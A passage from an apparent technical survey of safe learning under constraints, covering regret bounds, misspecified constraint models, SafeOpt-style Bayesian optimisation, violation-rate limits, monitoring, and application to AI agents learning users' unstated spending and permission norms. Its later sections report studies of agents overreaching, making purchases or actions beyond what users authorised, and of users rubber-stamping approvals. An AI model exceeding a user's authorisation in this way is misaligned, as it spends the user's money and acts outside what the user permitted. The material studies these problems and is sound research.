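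With high probability, this guarantee holds in every episode, but it averages over the learner's random choice, as do the limits on a distribution's average cost discussed earlier. The expected cost may be as high as 16 in the quarter of episodes in which the learner follows the promising policy.

Let Δ = τ − c₀ be the slack of the starting policy, and let Δ_max be the largest slack that any policy has. The 2024 paper proves regret of order √T/Δ² when Δ is below 1, and a lower bound of order √T/Δ_max. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the upper bound to √T/Δ for the same algorithm. They rearrange the mixing rule as

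λΔ = (1 − λ)(w − τ).

The left-hand side measures how often the learner falls back on the starting policy. On the right, 1 − λ is the probability that the learner follows the promising policy and gathers data about it. A large excess w − τ can therefore add much regret only in episodes where the learner is also likely to reduce its uncertainty. OSOCO's analysis works the same way. The earlier analysis of S-OPS left out the factor 1 − λ, which introduced a second factor of 1/Δ.

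Zuo and Stradi also show that a learner with little slack can safely look for a better starting policy. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, computes an optimistic estimate of Δ_max and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of a candidate policy. During the search it mixes each candidate with the original policy, as S-OPS does. It stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, and then runs S-OPS from the new policy. (It skips the search if the original policy already passes this test.) The total regret is of order

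√T/Δ_max + 1/(Δ·Δ_max),

ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. With Δ = 0.01, Δ_max = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is about 11,000, compared with 100,000 for √T/Δ.

They prove that both terms are necessary. For the second, they use two low-loss actions, one with slack Δ_max and one that breaks the limit, and the learner does not know which is which. To be safe in either case, it can try them in only about a fraction Δ/Δ_max of episodes. Each trial gives information of order Δ_max², so the learner needs on the order of 1/(Δ·Δ_max) episodes to tell the actions apart. An earlier lower bound by Pacchiano and colleagues has a term of order (1 − r₀)/Δ², where r₀ is the mean reward of the safe starting action. However, in that bound's construction, no other choice has more slack than the starting action.

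## When the assumed model of the constraint is wrong

A safe learner relies on several assumptions, including a bound on drift. The probability 1 − δ is the chance that noise doesn't mislead the learner, given that all of these assumptions are correct. If one is false, the true constraint may lie outside the confidence set however much data the learner collects, and the theorem no longer applies. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that when a method models the constraint as a Gaussian process, its safety guarantee depends in practice on the choice of kernel, on calibration and on the noise assumptions.

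A very small δ can give a false impression of safety. If a designer sets δ = 0.01 but sees a 10% chance that some assumption is false, the designer can bound the probability of a violation only by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. Lowering δ to one in a million reduces this bound only to about 0.1.

### What has to hold, and what the readings show

The table lists the assumptions that a learner relies on when it has linear constraints and direct noisy readings. The failures refer to the running example, a·x ≤ 0.5 with a = 1 and noise of 0.1.

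| Assumption | Example of a failure | Consequence | What the readings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constraint is linear | It curves upwards | The certified limit is too high | Nothing, if all actions so far had the same size |
| a is at most 2 | a is 3 | The first action, 0.25, has a constraint value of 0.75 | A clear excess, but only after the violation |
| The noise is 0.1 | It is 0.3 | A margin of two standard errors fails in 25% of runs instead of 2% | Too much spread in repeated readings |
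| Errors are independent | Each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one | 100 readings are worth about 5 | Long runs of readings on the same side of the prediction |
| Errors have mean zero | The sensor reads 5% low | The certified limit approaches 0.526 | Nothing |
| The stated slack is correct | The starting action is closer to the limit | The first steps away from it may be unsafe | An average that is too high at the starting action |
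| The list of constraints is complete | Nobody measures the voltage | The learner may break the voltage limit in every round | Nothing |

The learner can test the noise level, the noise's independence and the slack by repeating the starting action before taking any risk. More data won't expose a biased sensor or a missing constraint, because every reading is consistent with the model. Detecting either problem takes a second sensor, or someone who knows the system well enough to say what else could go wrong.

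### A curved constraint that looks linear

Now let the true constraint in the running example be

0.8x + 0.8x² ≤ 0.5.

At x = 0.25 the left-hand side is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so readings there fit a linear constraint with a = 1 exactly. But at x = 0.5 the true value is 0.6, while the linear model predicts 0.5. The largest safe action is about 0.435.

The explore-first learner plays 0.25 for 8,600 rounds and then certifies every action up to 0.496 as safe. The constraint value at 0.496 is 0.593, which exceeds the limit by more than 20 times the learner's safety margin of 0.004. Its readings now average 0.593 instead of the predicted 0.496. This discrepancy would be obvious after a few dozen rounds, but the learner no longer updates its safe set, so it breaks the constraint in all but about 90 of the remaining 991,400 rounds.

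A learner does better if it updates its estimate after every round, but how much better depends on its earlier data. The figures below are for error-free readings and a margin of two standard errors.

| Learner | Highest constraint value | Unsafe rounds | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,600 plays at 0.25, then a frozen set | 0.593 | 991,000 | 92,000 |
| 8,600 plays at 0.25, then an update every round | 0.593 | 170,000 | 420 |
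| 100 plays at 0.25, then an update every round | 0.542 | 60 | 0.7 |
| An update every round from the start | Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the learner sees the excess and retreats, but the 8,600 old readings keep pulling its estimate of a towards 1. The long record at a single cautious action slows the recovery here, even though such a record looks like an excellent basis for a safety case.

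The learner in the last row stays safe because it approaches the limit gradually and its estimate of *a* rises along the way. The estimate lags a little behind, which uses up part of the margin. With noisy readings, the learner has about a 6% chance of exceeding the true limit in a given late round, compared with 2% if the constraint were linear.

The explore-first learner would have detected the curvature if it had varied its actions. Suppose it plays 0.125 in half of the 8,600 rounds. The average reading there is 0.1125, while a linear constraint would give half the average at 0.25, which is 0.125. The difference is about seven standard errors. The learner can then treat (x, x²) as its action vector and fit two coefficients. With a margin of two standard errors, the fit certifies actions up to about 0.42, which are truly safe. The smaller exploratory actions add about 540 to the regret.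 With only 100 plays in total, the difference would be less than one standard error, and the learner would not detect the curvature.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a learner with a wrong model remains safe as long as the model errs on the pessimistic side. If the true constraint were 1.2x − 0.8x² ≤ 0.5, readings at 0.25 would again fit a = 1 perfectly, but every action up to 1 would be safe. The explore-first learner would then never violate the constraint, but it would lose about 0.5 in every round.

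### Wider confidence sets for a known error

Suppose the learner knows that the constraint differs from some linear function by at most ε at every action. The readings may then be off by ε in a consistent direction, which averaging doesn't remove. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these errors shift the predicted value at x by at most

ε Σ |xᵀV⁻¹x_s| ≤ ε√t·‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

The learner therefore adds ε√t to the confidence radius β, and another ε to the margin for the error at x itself. Since ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} shrinks no faster than 1/√t, the margin never falls to zero.

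Between 0 and 0.5, the curved constraint stays within 0.034 of the line 1.13x. A learner given ε = 0.034 for this range can certify actions up to about 0.41, and further readings don't extend this limit. It stays safe, but over a million rounds it loses about 25,000. If the constraint were linear with a = 1, the learner would stop 2ε short of the best action and lose about 69,000.

Similar terms appear in work on bandits without safety constraints. For rewards within ε of a linear function and k actions, *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) proves a regret bound of order

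√(dT log(Tk)) + ε√d·T·log T.

The second term grows faster than √T, and the paper shows that the bound is nearly tight when k is comparable to T. For Gaussian-process models whose error is certified to be at most ε, *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) has a regret term of 2εT, the same 2ε per round as in the linear example.

An ordinary bandit algorithm doesn't have to know ε. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) gives one that adapts to an unknown error and recovers the standard rates when the error is zero. A safe learner needs ε in advance, because it must certify an action as safe before it can find out how wrong the model is for that action. No published result for linear bandits seems to guarantee safety at every round when the constraint is within ε of linear.

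### SafeOpt and its bound on complexity

A more flexible model reduces the risk of assuming the wrong shape. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced SafeOpt in 2015, and TVSafeOpt extends it. SafeOpt doesn't require a formula for the constraint. It models the constraint with a Gaussian process, for which the user picks a kernel k(x, x′), a function that is large when x and x′ are close. The learner treats μ(x) ± βσ(x) as the range of plausible values at x, where μ(x) is the estimate and σ(x) is its standard deviation.

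In the basic version, the reward f is also the safety measure, and every action x must satisfy f(x) ≥ h for a given threshold h.

1. The learner certifies new actions from old ones. If x is already certified, ℓ(x) is the lower end of its range and L bounds the slope of f, then every x′ with ℓ(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h is safe.
2. It lists the certified actions that could still be the best, and those where a good reading would let it certify something new.
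3. It plays the action on these lists with the widest range, and updates the model.

The safety proof needs a β large enough for the ranges to contain f at all actions and in all rounds. With K for the matrix of kernel values between past actions, a valid choice is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

This closely resembles the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. The second term covers the noise, and B replaces S, the bound on the length of the constraint vector. B must be at least the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of sums of kernels and their limits. For f = Σ α_i k(·, x_i), the squared norm is ΣΣ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j). Functions that change a lot over short distances have a large norm, so B limits how complicated f may be.

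An engineer may know how quickly a temperature can rise with the current, but not the RKHS norm of the function that relates them. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. They also report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a rule of thumb, such as β = 2 or β = 3, instead of a valid β.

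An experiment tested how much this matters on 100 random functions with norm 10. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times on every function, with 20 measurements per run. The versions that used a bound B had δ = 0.01.

| Version | Runs that didn't start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
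| B = 2.5, too small | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10, correct | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20, too large | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO, which doesn't use B | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the learner broke the constraint in 13.4% of runs on the worst function, although the guarantee with δ = 0.01 is supposed to hold for each function. The average failure rate was 0.9%, which looks compatible with δ, so a tester who reported only averages would have missed the problem. Choosing a large B isn't a good solution either, since more than two thirds of the runs never made progress when B was twice the true norm.

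Relaxing the noise assumption does not solve this problem. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows any noise the user can sample from, but still assumes a known norm.

### Estimating the bound from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner estimate B as it goes. In each round, the learner generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, up to noise. It discards just under 80 with the largest norms and uses the next largest norm as its bound, unless a separate estimate from a neural network is higher. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound tightens.

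In a test with 200 functions, the estimate fell below the true norm twice. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. But its guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the paper's settings, there is 99% confidence that the learner stays safe throughout the run with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89.

The method also replaces one assumption with another, that the norm of the true function behaves like a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the true function. The test functions and the generated ones were both sums of kernels at random centres, so the two failures in 200 are weak evidence of how often the method would fail on functions of a different kind.

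Data alone can't show that an assumed norm bound is large enough, because the smallest-norm function that fits a finite set of points never has a larger norm than the true function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) instead estimates an upper bound by measuring on finer and finer grids and extrapolating the growth of the fitted norm. For sin(2πx) and one common kernel, the estimated bound was 65.03 and the true norm 64.69. With a rougher kernel, the estimated bound for the same function was 4.49873 and the true norm 4.49880, although the paper states that this method always gave an upper bound. The shortfall is tiny, but it shows that the extrapolation doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The method also needs noise-free readings across the whole domain, including actions that an online learner may not take.

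### Certificates from a slope bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety argument altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), still uses the process to decide which certified action to try next. To certify actions, it relies on a bound L on the slope and a bound E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x, it certifies every x′ with

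y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.

This is the earlier certificate from an exact value and a slope bound, except that the learner subtracts E to allow for noise. Safety is therefore certain if both bounds are right, and β becomes a tuning parameter that the user can change freely during a run.

LoSBO performed best in the table, but the researchers calculated the slope bound L from the true function, which a real user couldn't do. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that finding a valid bound isn't trivial in practice. Fiedler and colleagues also have no guarantee that LoSBO explores enough, and they suspect it could get stuck on some functions.

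In the running example with the curved constraint, suppose the noise stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and the learner knows the slope is at most 2.4. The constraint has an upper limit of 0.5, so after a reading y at x, the learner certifies every x′ with y + E + 2.4·|x′ − x| ≤ 0.5. With E = 0.1, it can eventually get close to x = 0.435 by waiting for low readings.

But near the limit, about half of the readings at safe actions are above 0.5 and look like violations. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E if these false alarms would be harmful. With E = 0.2, the learner can never certify an action whose true value is above 0.4, so it stops at 0.37 and loses about 69,000 over a million rounds.

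### A limit on the violation rate

If nobody can supply a believable bound of any kind, the designer can still limit how often the learner breaks the constraint. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, do this with SAFE-BOCP, a version of SafeOpt that adjusts β from its own record of violations. (Conformal prediction is a family of methods that correct a model's error bars using its past errors.) Let v_t be 1 if round t was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The learner keeps a running excess

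e_{t+1} = e_t + η(v_t − α′),

where η is a step size and α′ is slightly below the violation rate α that the user allows. It raises β as the excess grows. Once e_t reaches 1, β is infinite, and the learner plays only its known safe starting actions until the excess has fallen.

The excess can therefore never rise above 1 + η(1 − α′). Adding up the updates gives

Σ v_t ≤ α′T + (1 − e_1)/η + 1 − α′,

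and the algorithm chooses α′ to make the right-hand side equal to αT. This argument doesn't use any property of the constraint function. It does need αT to be at least 1 + (1 − e_1)/η, so that α′ isn't negative, which means the learner can't use it to promise zero violations.

Like the stagewise condition, this is much weaker than per-round feasibility. With α = 0.05, one round in twenty may be unsafe in every run. The rule also doesn't account for the size of a violation. When the excess is zero or below, β is zero, so the learner relies on its estimate without any margin and is likely to use much of its allowance of unsafe rounds.

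The learner has to find out after each round whether it broke the constraint. If that feedback is noisy, SAFE-BOCP needs a known bound on the tail of the noise, and the limit on the violation rate holds only with probability 1 − δ. Such a limit suits systems that can recover from a violation, such as a robot that can get up after a fall. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) builds on the same rule as SAFE-BOCP.

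### Monitoring and falling back

A designer can also keep the original model and check it during the run. It is better to compare the readings with the model's predictions than with the limit. In the curved example, suppose the explore-first learner pauses at 0.40 on its way up. The true value there is 0.448, so the action is safe and an alarm set at the limit of 0.5 would not go off. But the linear model predicts 0.40, and after 200 readings the difference is nearly seven standard errors. That exceeds even the strict threshold of 5.3 standard errors, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% over a million tests. The pause adds about 7 to the regret.

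The check works because the curve departs from the line gradually. If the constraint followed the line up to 0.45 and then jumped, no reading below 0.45 would reveal the jump. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown system. A learner that monitors its model doesn't have to assume the model is right, but it must assume that the model's errors grow slowly enough to notice.

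After an alarm, the learner can return to the starting action. This helps only if the starting action is still safe, which drift can change, and if the system can recover from whatever happened before the alarm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that papers that use a fallback action to obtain zero violation generally rely on two subtle assumptions: the violation in any one step is bounded, and the fallback satisfies the constraint with a known amount of slack. Knowing the slack lets the learner calculate how much weight to put on the fallback, but the calculation fails if a single step can cause unbounded violation.

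### Checklist for reviewing a guarantee

1. Does the probability cover the whole run or one round at a time? *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for example, calls its safety theorem "per-iteration safety".
2. What does the limit apply to? It may be the cost that occurs, its mean, or an average over the learner's own random choices.
3. Which possible harms have no constraint? The people who operate the system are better placed to answer this than the people who built the learner.
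4. Where did each number come from? This applies to the bounds on parameters, slope, noise, function norm and drift. A bound that someone fitted to past safe data describes only the actions in those data.
5. What evidence supports the slack of the starting action, how old is it, and did it come from the sensor that the learner will use?
6. At which actions have readings tested the form of the constraint? Ask for the prediction errors separately for small and large actions, because a good overall fit may come from a single operating point.
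7. Does the code use the constants from the theorem? If someone has replaced β with 2 because the correct value was too cautious, the theorem no longer covers the system.
8. Does the theorem apply at the planned horizon, and is its regret bound smaller than the regret of simply repeating the starting action?
9. Do the tests report the worst case as well as the average, and do any of them make an assumption false on purpose? A mildly curved constraint is a cheap first test for a linear learner.
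10. Who or what notices a violation, how many rounds does that take, and what does the system do next?

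## Using the model for AI agents that must learn unknown norms

An AI agent that shops, sends messages or manages files for someone must follow rules that the person has never fully stated. Current agents often miss such rules. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests whose unstated requirements the agent could discover by exploring, and the best model passed 48.3% of them. A designer could use safe learning theory to decide when an agent may act on what it has learned about a rule, if the agent has what the theory requires.

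### An assistant with an unstated spending limit

Suppose an assistant may buy household goods without asking, up to a price of m dollars that its user has never mentioned. If x is the price of a purchase, the constraint is x − m ≤ 0. After each purchase, the user either complains or doesn't. As with the noisy alarm described earlier, assume that the probability of a complaint is

1/(1 + e^{−(x − m)/10}).

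If m is 50, a 50-dollar purchase leads to a complaint half the time, and a 10-dollar purchase does 1.8% of the time.

| Ingredient | In the purchase case | Does the assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The price, and in practice also the seller, the return policy and the kind of item | Partly. Price is a number, but someone has to choose the other features and put them on a scale |
| Constraint value | x − m, or more generally how strongly the user would object | No. It has to infer this from complaints, using an assumed formula |
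| Limit | The unstated price m | Only if the user states it |
| Feedback | Complaints, thanks, returned items and silence | Yes, but users may not notice a purchase or may not bother to complain |
| Safe starting action | Buying nothing, or asking first | Usually, although buying nothing can do harm if the item is medicine |
| Slack | m, the distance between buying nothing and the limit | Not without outside knowledge, for example that this user never minds spending 10 dollars |

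In most of the earlier methods, the learner knew the limit and had to learn how quickly its actions used it up. Here the limit is unknown, so the assistant can't calculate the slack even though it knows a safe action.

### Refusing, buying cautiously and asking

If the assistant buys nothing, the user has no purchase to complain about, whatever the limit m is. Buying nothing is therefore safe, but the assistant learns nothing about m from it. The assistant can make a first purchase only if it already knows that m is above some positive amount.

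For some users there may be no such amount. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 annotators to act as a shopping agent's customer and choose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically" in 270 cases. Even when the item suited the customer, had a normal price and was returnable, annotators chose against automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements. For a user who always wants to confirm, refusing has zero slack, and the assistant is stuck like the learner at the origin in the earlier example.

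Now suppose the assistant does know that 10 dollars is acceptable. If it buys only at that price, where complaints are rare, it needs about 900 purchases to estimate m to within 5 dollars, at two standard errors. At three purchases a week, this takes almost six years. An assistant that raised its price as evidence came in would need fewer purchases, but its early progress would still be slow.

By asking the user, the assistant can learn about a purchase without making it. Asking about a 50-dollar purchase is safe even if the purchase isn't. If the user's answers follow the same formula as the complaints, 64 answers about prices near the limit give the same accuracy as the 900 purchases, though the assistant needs a few more answers to find the right price range. Questions take up the user's attention, which *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits with a budget for interruptions.

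The answers are useful only if they depend on whether the purchase is acceptable. If a user approves unacceptable purchases 10% of the time and the errors are independent, requiring two approvals reduces the error rate to 1%. But approving can become a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so this isn't an error rate. If users approved unacceptable requests just as often, however, requiring two approvals would still let 94% of them through.

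### Learning a person's constraints from answers

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that knows the reward of every action but not the constraint. In one example, a car manufacturer chooses from a list of driving controllers. Travel time is easy to calculate, but the manufacturer has to ask people whether the driving feels safe and comfortable. An action x has known reward θᵀx and is acceptable if φᵀx ≤ τ, where φ is unknown. Each query about x returns φᵀx plus noise.

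The Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL) algorithm sorts actions into those that are certainly acceptable, certainly unacceptable or not yet classified. It ignores any action with a lower reward than the best one it has certified as acceptable, and chooses queries that reduce its uncertainty about the rest. It returns the best acceptable action with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of queries grows like d/C², where C is the distance between the limit and the constraint value closest to it.

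This guarantee covers only the final choice. The learner may try unacceptable actions along the way, which does no harm in a simulator and would do none if a shopping assistant were asking about hypothetical purchases. When Lindner and colleagues let a learner query only actions it had already certified, it got stuck in every test problem except one they had designed to avoid this.

In a driving simulation, ACOL needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers, far more than any person would give. With narrower confidence intervals, chosen by trial and error, it found the right controller after about 1,000, but the guarantee no longer applied. The theory also assumes that the person's answers follow one fixed linear function. With yes-or-no answers, the probability of an objection has to equal the constraint value.

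The shopping study suggests that far fewer answers are enough for a weaker goal. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. With 30 to 40 labels, the model correctly predicted whether the annotator would allow an automatic purchase in a median of 79% of new cases. This is useful for personalisation but far from per-round feasibility. In a related test, more than a third of the purchases that the learned models allowed were ones the annotator had not authorised. With so few labels, a pessimistic version might allow hardly any purchases. The purchases were also invented and cost the annotators nothing.

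### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the run. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus the agent's.

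The agent can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. If it uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. But Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

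The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets the right action in each one independently. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It never asks about at least 9,000 sections, where it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 10,000.

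The agent can do better if the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent can then use a standard online learning algorithm to propose an action. It takes that action if the current situation is close to one in which the mentor chose it, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk of each one. As T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero.

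Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also maximise a reward and whose actions can permanently change the situations they face later. With n features describing a situation, the regret and the number of questions are both of order

T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},

up to logarithmic factors. For five features and a million rounds, this is about 316,000, so even if the constants are ignored, the agent may have to ask in almost a third of all rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of data could improve them.

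This approach relies on the mentor instead of a safe starting action with slack or readings of the constraint. The mentor must always be available and must never change policy. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. The agent must also measure the distance between situations without error, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs.

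### How language models learn rules from feedback

Recent experiments test whether language models can learn hidden rules at all, usually without requiring them to act safely while they learn. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model in a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, for example about which exit to use. For 200 steps, the model pursues its own task and sees what everyone does. Anyone who breaks the rule immediately receives a public mark. *NormGym* then tests the model in new situations without letting it learn further.

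Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven language models, completing its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests on a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but this rose to 90.7% when the researchers gave it the rule, so it failed mainly because it hadn't learned the rule. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from permitted behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept treating a move as forbidden while other agents made it 173 times without penalty. Learning so little from other agents is a serious weakness for safe learning, because watching others is harmless and a safe learner can't rely on its own violations.

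Written feedback can be more informative than a complaint signal because it may name the broken rule. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) proposes TRACE, an algorithm that treats each rule it extracts from the user's words as a guess. TRACE produces several outputs that obey the guessed rule and adopts it only if the feedback never contradicts it. In a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded in 73% of runs with up to 20 outputs and 86% with up to 60, compared with at most 42% and 48% for prompting methods. When the researchers corrupted half of the extracted rules, TRACE succeeded in 60% of runs, while a method that adopted rules immediately succeeded in 8%.

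TRACE's theorems assume that the learner already has a finite list of candidates that includes the true rules. Its tests also expose the user to unsuitable suggestions, which matters little for films but would matter for purchases. The barrier method of Chen and colleagues comes closer to staying safe during learning, but only on average.

The assistant could also ask for the limit once and treat it as known. The 16 models in the shopping study respected stated price ceilings. Under the more permissive instructions, they bought an otherwise suitable item 91% to 99% of the time when it was priced below the ceiling, but only 0.4% of the time when it was priced 20% above. But they also bought items when the product information didn't resolve the customer's main concern, so a price ceiling covers only part of what users care about.

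Users may also find it hard to write down the remaining norms. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that, across the study's 113 participants, user-written rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or letting a model review the actions.

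### How well norms fit the model

The strongest argument for using the theory is that it makes a vague promise specific. If a company says that its assistant stays within each user's limits, a reviewer can ask which purchases the company knew to be acceptable at the start, how the assistant converts complaints into an estimate of the limit, and how quickly the company assumes the limit can change. Without answers, the company has no basis for claiming that the assistant stays within the limits with a probability such as 1 − δ.

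If users report only a fifth of the complaints that the formula predicts, the complaint rate never exceeds 20%, however expensive the purchases are. An assistant that relies on the formula takes a 20% rate to mean that it is still 14 dollars below the limit, so it keeps raising its price. It could notice that the rate has stopped rising, but only after it has overspent. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) includes this problem in its benchmark by simulating a busy user who doesn't monitor the agent.

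Approval can also be ambiguous, since a user who accepts one purchase may not have meant to authorise the next. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines what agents' memory systems store after a user accepts a proposed arrangement. The systems recorded the arrangement as a general preference in 75% of cases when the user had agreed explicitly, and in 35% when the agreement was only implied.

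Norms also depend on context. The theory allows for this if the agent can observe the relevant context and has learned how it affects the norms. In the shopping study, annotators allowed automatic purchase in 50% of hotel cases but only 25% of fashion cases. For the one annotator who judged every case, a model trained on one domain was right only about 31% of the time in the other, compared with 83% to 91% when trained and tested in the same domain.

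When several people share an account, the assistant can treat each person's limit as a separate constraint and satisfy all of them. This fails if one person wants an automatic purchase and another forbids it, because no action satisfies both. The theory has no rule for deciding whose objection should count.

If norms change over time, the model needs a bound on how much they drift. But a user who loses a job may lower the spending limit from 50 dollars to 10 overnight, and a bound that allows for such jumps would leave the assistant with very few purchases it could certify as within the limit. It would be better for the user to tell the assistant about the change directly, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke permissions they have already given.

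The geometry may be the hardest part to adapt. The √T methods scale a risky action back towards a safe one, but an assistant can't send half an email, and a cheaper product may raise different objections. Similarity is also difficult to define. A bottle of wine and a bottle of olive oil may cost about the same and come from the same shop, but a user who doesn't drink would accept only the oil. If the features leave out alcohol, the assistant treats approval of the oil as evidence that the wine is acceptable and doesn't recognise that it should ask.
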